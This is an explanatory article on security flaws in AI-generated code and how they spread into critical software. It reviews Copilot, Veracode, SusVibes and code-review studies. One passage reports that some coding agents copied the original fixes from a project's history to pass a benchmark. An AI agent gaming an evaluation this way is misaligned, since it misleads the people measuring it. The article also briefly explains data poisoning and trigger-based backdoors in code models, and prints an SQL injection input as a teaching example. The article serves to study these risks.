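# AI-generated code as a route for model flaws into critical software

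## How a model's mistake can end up in software that runs no AI

AI-written code is code generated mainly by an artificial intelligence (AI) model, regardless of who accepted it. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce more text, including code. The first widely used AI coding products appeared in 2021 and completed the line a programmer was typing. Later products write whole programs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the AI-generated share of Google's new code at about 50% by early 2026.

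Code written by an AI model can run without the model. A payment system or a pump controller can therefore contain AI-written code but no AI, and its owner may not know that a model helped write it. Any mistakes the model made could remain in the code.

Programmers use the models as coding assistants, which propose code for a person to accept, edit or reject, and as coding agents, which plan, write, run and submit changes themselves while a person directs them or reviews the result. Either can have a model flaw, meaning a tendency to produce wrong or insecure output rather than any single bug it causes.

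A bug that an attacker can use is a vulnerability. The public CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each known vulnerability in a particular piece of software its own number, such as CVE-2021-44228. The CWE list (Common Weakness Enumeration), also public, sorts weaknesses by type, such as CWE-119, which is reading or writing outside the bounds of a block of memory.

Software teams try to catch flaws before release. In code review, another programmer reads a change before it is added to the program. Tests run the program on sample inputs, and static analysis checks the code for known bad patterns without running it. The escape rate is the share of flaws that get past these checks into a release. Nearly all programs also include outside code, called dependencies, and those have dependencies of their own.

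Some software matters more than the rest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew up a definition of critical software in 2021, under a presidential order on cybersecurity. Software is critical if it contains, or directly depends on, a component with at least one of these attributes:

- it runs with elevated privileges or manages privileges;
- it has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources;
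- it controls access to data or to operational technology, the systems that run physical machinery;
- it performs a function critical to trust;
- it operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

In everyday use, "critical software" more loosely means any software whose failure or misuse would seriously harm essential services, safety or the security of many other systems.

### One flaw, from training data to a water pump

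The following case is invented, but it uses a real programming task that Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) gave to five models in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The task is to write a C function that copies a given number of bytes from one place in memory to another. The destination holds 256 bytes, and the prompt adds that there is plenty of room.

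A safe version first checks that the number is no larger than 256. Models learn mostly from public code, and plenty of it skips that check. Ji and colleagues point out that the big public repositories contain code with known vulnerabilities and largely do not enforce secure practices. Model developers have also tended to measure whether generated code works, which doesn't show whether it is safe, since a copy without the check also works.

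Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to write this function for a small open-source library that reads messages from sensors. The assistant proposes the copy without the check. The programmer tries it on a forty-byte message, sees the message arrive intact and accepts the code. A coding agent could also write the function, run a test that passes and submit the change on its own.

A colleague reviews the change late in the day, along with thirty others, and misses the flaw. The project's tests send messages of ordinary length, which don't trigger it. A static analysis tool might well flag the copy if the project runs one, but such tools are more likely to miss the problem when the length comes from elsewhere in the program. The project then publishes a new version with the flaw in it. A manufacturer of pump controllers includes the library in its product. Other companies include it without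 knowing, because something else they use depends on it. Anyone who can send the controller a message of 300 bytes can now write 44 bytes past the end of the buffer. That may only crash the controller, or it may let the attacker run commands on it.

Log4Shell, a vulnerability that people wrote without AI, shows how far a small flaw can spread through reused code. Log4j is a free, volunteer-maintained library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a contributor offered a data-lookup feature in July 2013, and the project's team reviewed and accepted it. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported that an attacker who could get chosen text into a log message could make the machine load and run the attacker's code. The developers told the Board that automated security testing would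 not have caught this. Google (2021) counted over 17,000 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, or roughly 4% of the total. In an earlier, wider count of about 35,900 packages, most had inherited the code indirectly, a majority of them five levels down. Nobody had a list of Log4j's users, and one US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. Attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and by July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through it. The Board still expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer.

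### Why correcting the model does not correct the code

If the company behind the assistant learns of the missing check and retrains or withdraws the model, the pump controller stays the same, because the code the programmer accepted has no link back to the model. A change to the model affects only what it proposes from then on, and Ji and colleagues note that attempts to patch such models may not be fully reliable because their output is probabilistic.

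Shipped code improves only through ordinary updates. Someone has to find the flaw in the library and publish a corrected version, every program that includes the library has to adopt that version, and the pump's operator has to install the result. Java projects commonly specify an exact version of each dependency, as Google explained, so a fix often spreads only when each maintainer in the chain acts. Google also found that fewer than half of the Java packages affected by earlier critical vulnerabilities had ever been fixed. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, reported in *Log4j in 2025* (2025) that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times that year, and that 13% of those downloads still contained Log4Shell, about four years after safe versions came out.

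Users could search for Log4j by its name and version number, but an insecure pattern that a model has written into ten thousand unrelated projects has no such identifiers. The copies differ in small ways, there may be no record of which lines came from a model, and someone has to find and fix each copy separately.

### Scattered errors, habits and trained-in behaviour

Not every model flaw would spread like that. Many errors are scattered, like those of a hurried programmer. A model might miscount a loop in one program and fail to release memory in another. Because its output is partly random, the same request a minute later may produce correct code. Finding one of these errors therefore doesn't lead an attacker to others.

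A habitual mistake is more troublesome because the model makes the same insecure choice for any user who gives it a certain kind of task, which puts the same weakness in otherwise unrelated programs. Different models can share a habit because they learn from much the same public code. In Ji and colleagues' test, the three most common types of bug, all memory errors, appeared in the output of all five models. A model with old training data may also keep recommending an outdated version of a library with known vulnerabilities. Models sometimes invent package names, and some of these names recur from one model to another. An attacker can publish a malicious package under such a name and wait for programmers to install it.

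Training can also leave a model with behaviour that its developers didn't intend or know about. This can happen by accident, for instance when further training for working code leads a model to give security less weight. An attacker might also cause it deliberately through data poisoning, planting files in public repositories in the hope that a model will learn from them and suggest a malicious package more often. Or the attacker might give the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger and that may persist even if developers try to remove it.

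Habits come from training too, so the line between a habit and an accident of training is blurred. For anyone checking a model, the practical difference is between habits and backdoors. A large enough sample of ordinary output will usually expose a habit, but a backdoor can remain hidden until someone supplies the trigger.

### Counting the flaws

A simple piece of accounting holds these matters together:

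flaws released = amount of AI-written code × flaws per unit of code × escape rate

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe one company in two successive years, with three versions of the second year.

| Case | AI-written lines | Flaws per 1,000 lines | Escape rate | Flaws released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 2 | 10% | 200 |
| Year 2, better model | 4 million | 1 | 10% | 400 |
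| Year 2, better model, overloaded reviewers | 4 million | 1 | 15% | 600 |
| Year 2, better model, stronger checks | 4 million | 1 | 4% | 160 |

The model in year 2 makes half as many mistakes per line, but the company releases twice as many flaws because it produces four times as much code. To keep the total at 200 flaws, it would have to cut the escape rate to 5%. In general, the total rises whenever the product of volume and escape rate grows by a larger factor than the flaw rate falls. Real flaw rates may not be falling much. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports that the average pass rate in the security company Veracode's tests of models was 56% in 2026, against 55% a year earlier.

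This does not mean that AI-written code is worse than human code. If the company's programmers would otherwise have written a million lines by hand in year 2 and released 200 flaws, the better model at an unchanged escape rate has added 200 flaws and three million lines of software. Whether the extra software is worth the extra flaws depends on what it is for. The formula also counts only flaws at release and leaves out later fixes, which people increasingly make with AI's help. An AI-found flaw is one that AI discovers in existing code, whoever wrote it, so a rising number of them does not show that models are writing worse code.

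Harm also depends on how serious each flaw is and how many systems include it. Suppose 396 of the 400 flaws are in programs that run on ten systems each, and the other four are in a library that ends up on 50,000 systems (these numbers are invented too). Those four then account for about 98% of the places an attacker could find a flaw, which a count of bugs alone would not show.

### Whether it matters who wrote the code

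In November 2024, Ji and colleagues reported that a checking program had flagged bugs in about 48% of the code samples from their five models. They regarded this as a rough upper bound because the prompts were meant to provoke bugs. They were more worried about the supply chain. As companies accept AI-written code into existing products, its weaknesses reach everyone who relies on those products, and some of the code becomes training data for later models.

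In 2026 Gekker and colleagues made the stronger claim that models may spread insecure patterns faster than review and repair can keep pace, and that the risk is systemic. They include the configuration files that set up cloud servers and control who has access to them, which models also increasingly write. Their agenda, which draws on interviews and a workshop of 14 experts, ranks research on secure code generation fifth in importance among priorities for AI security but does not list it among the ten most cost-effective. The paper offers informed opinion rather than a measurement of harm, and it discloses that some of that opinion comes from people whose companies sell AI security services.

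The opposing view is that all code has bugs and that the existing checks apply whoever wrote it. A missing length check is the same defect whether a model or an engineer introduced it, and static analysis tools treat the two alike. Ji and colleagues concede much of this. They note that developers have always written insecure code, and that established frameworks for secure development already call for checks on all code "regardless of its authorship". Human-written software also has a poor security record. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describing manually produced software as "consistently vulnerable" and the chance to disrupt it as "a huge opportunity, but not without risk of its own".

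Much of the disagreement is about the escape rate, the share of flaws that get past checks. If checks keep up with the volume of code, AI authorship mostly adds to a familiar problem. If a reviewer who used to read fifty changes a week now has to read five hundred, more flaws will get through even though no tool has got worse. Even when checks keep up, a model can repeat the same flaw in many programs, and a check that misses it once will probably miss it everywhere.

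People introduced the Log4Shell flaw without AI, and it passed an established review process. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security implications could have found the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers who maintained the software did not have the resources for one. Ji and colleagues expect review of AI-written code to be similarly uneven. They think large companies with thorough review may catch many of the models' mistakes, while small firms and individuals may lack the means to check the code or not think to do so.

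## GitHub Copilot and the laboratory tests that followed

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, released a preview of its coding assistant Copilot in June 2021. Copilot suggested the next lines of the program a person was editing. It used a version of Codex, a model OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub. GitHub acknowledged that this code included insecure patterns that Copilot might repeat. In August 2021, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad et al., 2021) reported the first systematic test of how often Copilot suggested insecure code.

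The study used 89 scenarios, each a short program with a gap for Copilot to fill. Of these, 54 covered 18 weaknesses from the CWE Top 25, a yearly list of the most dangerous types, with three scenarios in C or Python for each. Another 17 were variations on a single database task, and 18 were in Verilog, a language for designing chips. The starting code in the first 54 was safe, but the gap came where a careless completion could introduce the weakness. In one scenario, the program generated three random numbers and Copilot had to add code to turn them into text. Its top suggestion reserved 32 characters for each number, but a number of that kind can need 48, so a long one would overwrite neighbouring memory.

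The researchers asked Copilot for 25 completions of each scenario and threw out duplicates and anything that would not compile, which left 1,689 programs. They checked most of these with CodeQL, GitHub's own static analysis tool, and read the rest themselves. They counted a program as vulnerable only if it had the weakness its scenario was about, ignoring any others, and counted doubtful cases as safe. They did not check whether the code did what the scenario asked.

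About 40% of the programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable. In the main set the rate was 50% for C and 38% for Python, and in Verilog it was 28%. The top suggestion, which a hurried programmer is most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 main scenarios. Results varied widely between scenarios. All 24 completions of one C program used a block of memory without checking that the allocation had succeeded, while none of the 18 completions of a web-redirect task had the weakness being tested. For storing passwords, Copilot often chose MD5, a scrambling method that was once good practice but is now easy to break. Pearce and colleagues attributed this to old code in the training data.

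### Two queries that pass the same test

The database task concerned SQL injection, one of the best-known weaknesses on the CWE list. Programs use the language SQL to ask a database for information. Both of these Python functions look up a customer's orders:

```python
def orders_joined(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

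def orders_parameterised(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

A test that looks up Alice's orders passes with either function. But the first function pastes the name into the text of the query, so a visitor who enters `x' OR '1'='1` as a name changes the query itself. The query now matches any order for which the customer is x or 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the visitor sees everyone's orders. The second function passes the name separately, and the database treats it as a name whatever characters it contains. Since no customer has that name, the result is empty.

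The joined version doesn't even work for every customer name. It fails for O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the name too early, and a tester who tried only Alice would miss the problem.

Pearce and colleagues tested how much the wording of a prompt affects this weakness. The basic prompt asked for a function to remove an email address from a site's subscription lists, and 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. Rewording the comment that described the task raised the number to 10, as did adding the words "in a secure manner". Naming a respected Python developer as the file's author lowered it to 4, while naming the paper's lead author gave 11 of 24. With so few programs per prompt, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers warned that their samples might be too small for statistical conclusions.

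The surrounding code had an effect too large to be chance. None of 18 completions were vulnerable when the file already contained another database function that was safe, compared with 17 of 18 when that function was unsafe. A project with many old queries built by joining strings is therefore likely to get more of them.

This happens because such models produce a likely continuation of the text they are given, and unsafe code is likely to be followed by more unsafe code. When the surrounding code doesn't indicate which approach to use, the model follows patterns that were common in its training data, and old public code often builds queries by joining strings.

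Someone who asks for a customer's orders also rarely adds that strangers must not be able to read the rest of the data. An experienced programmer adds that condition unasked, but a model has to infer it. When developers train a model further by rewarding code that passes tests, both functions above earn the full reward, so the model can become much better at writing working queries without any pressure to prefer safe ones.

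### Repeating the test and comparing Copilot with people

A second team, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, repeated the Python part of the experiment with a newer Copilot in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (2023). Using 29 of the original scenarios, they found that 112 of 411 programs (27%) were vulnerable, compared with about 37% for the same scenarios in 2021. GitHub had added a filter in February 2023 for some common insecure patterns, including SQL injection and passwords written directly into code.

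The improvement was uneven. One database scenario went from 8 vulnerable programs out of 12 to none out of 16, but another, which records a share purchase, went from 12 out of 25 to 19 out of 27. Copilot also more often wrote code that read YAML, a common format for settings and data, in a way that let an attacker inject commands. Part of the overall fall came from a change in the measuring tool. Four scenarios had relied on custom CodeQL checks that no longer ran on the newer version of CodeQL, so Majdinasab and colleagues substituted others, which found no vulnerabilities. Without those four scenarios, the share of vulnerable programs in the paper's counts fell less, from 38% to 31%.

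Neither experiment shows whether people would have done better. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) investigated this in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, using 153 places in C and C++ projects where a person had introduced a vulnerability that later received a CVE number. They cut each file off just before the faulty lines and let Copilot continue. It wrote the same bug in 51 cases (33%) and the eventual repair in 39 (25%). They did not check the security of the different code it wrote in the other 63. Where the original bug was a missing check on input, Copilot never supplied the repair.

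Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers, but their design makes that result almost inevitable. They sampled only places where a person had introduced a bug, so the human failure rate is 100% by construction. A second programmer, given the same 153 files, would surely have avoided some of the bugs too. A fair comparison would also need places where people had written safe code, to measure how often Copilot introduced bugs there. Copilot's training data may also have included some of these projects and their fixes, and the researchers had no way to tell.

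### Newer models on a fixed set of tasks

Copilot's early models are long obsolete, and the longest-running record of newer ones comes from Veracode, which tests each new generation of models on 80 tasks. Each task asks for a function in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python that can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. In 2025 Veracode reported insecure code in 45% of cases, and its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gives the same figure after tests of more than 150 models in all. Over roughly three years, the share of code without syntax errors rose from about 50% to over 95%. Veracode describes the difference between these results as a gap between code that works and code that works securely, but code without syntax errors may still not do its job.

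Veracode sells scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in poor results, and it grades the models' code with its own scanner. The choice of which weaknesses to test matters even more. Models wrote safe code in 82% of the tasks on SQL injection and 86% of those on encryption methods. The rate was only 15% for cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a visitor's text in a way that lets it run as code, and 13% for log injection, where a visitor's text can forge entries in a program's records. The average near 55% mostly reflects this mix of tasks. If Veracode had tested only SQL injection and encryption, the models would have passed more than 80% of the time.

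Veracode suggests that the results are weak because a model has to trace input through the program and sanitise it at the right point, whereas a parameterised query is a local pattern that a model can memorise. Veracode attributes Java's 29% pass rate to the large amount of old Java code in public repositories.

By summer the average had barely changed. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 68% (Underhill, 2026, *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*), below the 70% to 72% that Veracode had recorded for GPT-5 models with extended reasoning, which work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, and six of the eleven models on the summer leaderboard scored between 50% and 53%.

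A smaller test also gives little reason to expect each release to be more secure. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave 26 Python tasks to four Claude models, twenty times each, and scanned the first drafts with two tools, CodeQL and Bandit. The scanners found no problems in 54% of drafts from Opus 4.8 and 31% from Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Sonnet 5 did worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at 35% compared with 47%.

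Surikov then had the models repair their own code, using the scanners' findings and a second model's review. The share of clean code rose to 65% to 75%, depending on the model, but 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of problem. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in five other models. Every method tested could remove SQL injection completely. Missing input checks were much harder to fix, and the code that models added to clean up input was a common source of new weaknesses.

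### What scanners miss and attacks find

Most of these scores depend on static analysis, which can miss real flaws and flag safe code. It looks for known patterns, so it readily spots a query built by joining strings but does poorly on anything that depends on what the program is for. It can't tell, for example, which uploaded files a particular site should treat as dangerous. Pearce and colleagues found that CodeQL often could not determine the size of a block of memory, which it needs to detect an overflow. They left out seven of the Top 25 weaknesses, mostly because CodeQL could not check for them or because judging them requires knowledge of the whole system.

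False alarms also come from missing context. A function that doesn't clean its input may look unsafe in a short excerpt because the excerpt leaves out the part of the program that already cleaned it.

A successful attack on a running program leaves little doubt that the flaw is real. *BAXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark by Vero and colleagues, has models write 392 backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. It tests whether each one works, then tries prepared attacks on it. At least one attack succeeded against about half of the working programs written by models of early 2025. The true share of vulnerable programs may be higher, because a failed attack proves only that that particular attack didn't work.

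Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, moved the tests to real projects and used coding agents. In vibe coding, a person describes what they want and an agent writes the code, which gets little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks, each based on a vulnerability that people introduced into an open-source Python project and later fixed. For each task, the researchers took the project as it was before the fix, removed the affected feature and asked an agent to write it again. The task description covered only what the feature should do, though a general instruction reminded the agent to consider security. The researchers then ran the project's functional tests, along with security tests based on those that came with the original fix.

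Claude Sonnet 4, running in an agent framework called SWE-agent, produced a working feature in 57% of tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. Roughly four in five of its working features were therefore insecure. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in the same framework, had the highest share of solutions that were both working and secure, at 12.9%.

One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. A safe version does the same slow calculation even when an account has no usable password. The agent's version returned immediately in that case, so an attacker who measures response times can work out which usernames exist. Its answers are always correct, and a scanner would be unlikely to flag any line of it.

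Telling the agent exactly which weakness to avoid raised the share of secure solutions only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer features worked. These percentages call for the same caution as Asare's because Zhao and colleagues chose places where the original programmers had failed, so those programmers' first attempts would score zero on the security tests.

Endor Labs, which sells security products, has extended SusVibes to newer agents. In April 2026 the highest secure score in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 running in the coding tool Cursor, about twice the best result in the original paper. In OpenAI's own tool, Codex, the same model produced almost as many secure solutions (22.4%) but far fewer working ones (62.6%, against 84.9% in Cursor). Nearly all of the extra working solutions in Cursor were therefore insecure.

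Scores on this leaderboard are only loosely comparable over time because Endor Labs has had to change the rules. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* explains that some agents had copied the original fix from a project's saved history, so the company added checks for cheating. It also now excludes tasks that a model seems to have solved from memory. Under the revised rules, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads on both function and security, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*.

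The newest agents do better on security than those of 2025, but as of April even the best failed about three-quarters of the tasks when security was part of the grading.

### Why published rates differ so widely

Studies of code from ordinary use report much lower rates. DevGPT is a public collection of code from programmers' real conversations with ChatGPT. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* ran several scanners over 2,315 of its snippets in C, C++ and C#. Manual checks of every warning confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, about 2% of the total.

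Studies of code that people put into public projects fall between that and the laboratory figures. Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. According to Surikov's summary, 12.1% of the files had at least one weakness that a scanner could detect, and Python had the highest rates. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), by Fu and colleagues, looked at snippets in public projects and found higher rates, nearly 30% for Python and 25% for JavaScript.

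Much of the spread comes from what each study divides by. Suppose a model writes 1,000 snippets, and only 50 of them do anything that could involve a particular set of weaknesses, such as querying a database with a visitor's input. If the model gets 40% of those 50 wrong, it has written 20 vulnerable snippets. A laboratory that tests only the risky tasks will report 40%, and a study of all the snippets will report 2%. (The numbers are invented, but they show that both rates can be true of the same model.)

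| Rate | Share of what | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| About 40% (Pearce and colleagues) | Completions of programs with a gap at a risky point | How often did Copilot go wrong in 2021 when a task invited a known weakness? |
| About 45% (Veracode) | Functions that could be safe or unsafe | Are newer models better at four particular weaknesses? |
| 79% (Zhao and colleagues) | One agent's working features, in places where people once left a hole | If the feature works, is it safe to accept without review? |
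| 12% (Schreiber and Tippe) | Public files attributed to AI | How often does a scanner find something in AI-written files that people kept? |
| 2% (DevGPT study) | Snippets from real conversations | How common are confirmed flaws in everyday answers? |

Someone deciding whether to let an agent write a login page should look at the high figures, because such a page has many places where a security mistake is possible. The low figures are more useful for estimating how many flaws a large and varied body of code contains. A whole file has more room for error than a ten-line snippet, so the gap between 12% of files and 2% of snippets is smaller than it looks.

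The 2% is also probably too low, even for the snippets it covers, because the researchers could confirm only what a scanner had flagged, and many snippets would not compile or lacked the surrounding code. One was a single line that wrote a message to an error log. When the researchers later asked AI models to look for vulnerabilities, the models reported several possible types in that line, though it had no real security problem. Schreiber and Tippe's 12.1% may be off in either direction, since it counts what a scanner can detect.

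The laboratory rates describe code before anyone has had a chance to reject it, so they don't measure how many flaws a programmer would catch. They also lack a human score on the same tasks. The DevGPT study's researchers did compare AI with people, and judged the AI-written code about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code by human developers.

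## Do programmers catch the mistakes?

In 2022 two research groups ran controlled experiments on whether programmers with a coding assistant write less secure code than those without one, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Two experiments from 2022

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave short programming tasks to 47 people, 85% of them students. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, which participants could question in a side window and copy from. The other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web, had up to two hours and knew that the tasks concerned security. Two researchers graded the answers.

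| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

These gaps are less certain than they look because each person in the smaller group counts for seven percentage points. In the paper's text, 36% of people with the assistant wrote database code open to SQL injection, against 7% of those without, but the results table puts the second figure at 21%, a difference of two people. After the researchers adjusted for experience and security training, the overall effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

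People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, in every task. One participant asked it to sign a message and got code that wouldn't run because a library was missing. The participant added the library, tested that the function worked and submitted it, but the code was still insecure. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking it enough. The assistant may also have replaced useful web searches. Some people without it learned online to fully resolve a file path before checking which folder it leads to, a step the assistant's code usually skipped.

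Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (*Lost at C*, 2022) gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list. Half had a Copilot-like assistant that ran a smaller Codex model (code-cushman-001). Three of the researchers then spent 66 person-hours checking the submissions for security bugs, without knowing which group had written them.

The study concluded that programmers using the assistant produced severe bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the unassisted group's, a tolerance the researchers had chosen in advance. The evidence that the rate stayed within this tolerance was statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed significance for those that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06). The measured rate per line was lower with the assistant, by up to 22%. The rate per working function was slightly higher, at 2.24 severe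 bugs against 2.14.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the assisted group's bugs came from. The students had typed 63% of them and accepted 36% from suggestions. These figures were close to each source's share of the code, so suggested code was about as buggy as code the students typed. One memory error appeared in the work of 24 participants, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion.

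The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Each of Perry's tasks depended on a security decision, such as which encryption method to use, and the assistant often made that decision by supplying a whole function. Sandoval's participants wrote 60% of the code themselves, in C, where students without help already left more than two severe bugs in each working function. Suggestions of similar quality could hardly make that much worse. Perry's C task fits this explanation. It was the only task where the assisted group did no worse, and nobody copied the assistant's output directly, partly because it kept answering in JavaScript or Go. The choice of participants explains less, since both studies used mostly students.

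For the same reason, neither experiment can show how an expert maintainer would handle a change that a 2026 agent made across a large project. Agents leave people less code to write and fewer chances to intervene. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports that agents wrote over 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases and stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Scanners found vulnerabilities in vibe-coded changes at about 3.8 times the rate for code that people wrote alone, though the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work people give agents.

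### How often people review AI-written changes

On GitHub, programmers and agents usually propose changes as pull requests, which others can read and comment on before someone merges them into the project. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people made with and without an agent in the same popular projects. Among merged pull requests, no person other than the author had reviewed or commented on 79% of those made with an agent, compared with 19.8% of those made without an agent.

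| Who made the merged change | No review or comment from another person | Average comments | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with an agent | 87% | 0.18 | 4 hours |
| Newcomer alone | 23% | 2.99 | 3.7 days |
| Established contributor with an agent | 61% | 0.68 | 1 day |
| Established contributor alone | 15% | 2.58 | 2.3 days |
| Agent under its own account | 2% | 3.25 | 2.4 days |

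(Newcomers here are people with no earlier code in the project, and established contributors are the top half of those who had some.)

Projects normally review newcomers' work most closely, so it is odd that newcomers with agents got the least attention. Gao and colleagues suspect that these newcomers' changes were mostly easy, but did not check. Some of the newcomers may also have been regular contributors using a second account. The time to merge is mostly waiting, so four hours is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading.

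Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same collection of agents' pull requests but found a much smaller difference between reviews of agent and human changes. Of 33,596 agent changes, 61% had no recorded review and only 16% had a review involving a person. But in projects with both kinds of change, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human ones. The two studies disagree mainly about human-written code, where Gao and colleagues found that another person responded to about 80% of merged changes. This may be partly because Duma and colleagues counted any change without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer can read a change closely and approve it without commenting.

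About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on changes made by humans.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double the number of changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's internal records to follow 802 of its developers until April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

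Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes within two weeks. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about security, because a function with an injection flaw works normally until someone attacks it. He and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures can miss defects.

### Reviewers who know that AI helped

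Reading AI-written code more suspiciously might make up for some of the lost attention. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones but described checking both in much the same ways. Other practitioners describe reviewers becoming less suspicious. One quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) says that with polished AI code, "reviewers pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster".

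In experiments, labelling code as AI-assisted makes little difference to how programmers review it. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. A note that the code's author had used AI changed neither the ratings nor the number of comments, though some reviewers may not have noticed it. Engineers did rate identical code as less secure when it was attributed to a junior colleague. Some left no comments on code with planted bugs until the researchers required at least one.

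*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python files with planted faults. They looked at a passage for up to 60% longer when a label attributed it to AI, which for one 25-line passage meant about 15 extra seconds. Many said they had read such code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it the same way with or without the label.

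Neither team measured how many of the planted bugs people found. Humans wrote nearly all the code, so the experiments tested the effect of a label rather than how well people spot a model's mistakes. To measure the share of flaws that reviewers miss, an experiment would need to plant flaws in changes written by agents and count how many an experienced reviewer catches.

### Fewer minutes for each change

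Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for review, and one change in ten contains a flaw (all the numbers here are invented).

| Changes per week | Minutes per change | Flaws submitted | Flaws released if reviewers miss 10% | Flaws released if reviewers miss 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 160 | 15 | 16 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 320 | 7.5 | 32 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

If reviewers work the same hours but receive four times as many changes, they have a quarter of the time for each. If they still miss 10% of flaws, and each change contains as many flaws on average as before, four times as many flaws will be released. Both results are arithmetic, but the claim that hurried reviewers will miss 20% needs evidence. They might miss no more than before if the extra changes are simple, or far more if finding a flaw takes ten uninterrupted minutes.

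There is little direct evidence on whether programmers catch these mistakes. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but people also look longer at a bug once they have spotted it. At He's company, the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61 while the number of changes per reviewer doubled. A reviewer there who spent the same hours per week on reviews would have had less than a third as much time per line as before.

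The time available for review may not stay fixed either, because open-source maintainers also have to investigate bug reports. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copilot or Culprit?* that the share of these reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026 across 101 projects. More of these AI-related reports are proving valid, which is good for the software but still takes maintainers' time.

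### AI reviewers as extra capacity

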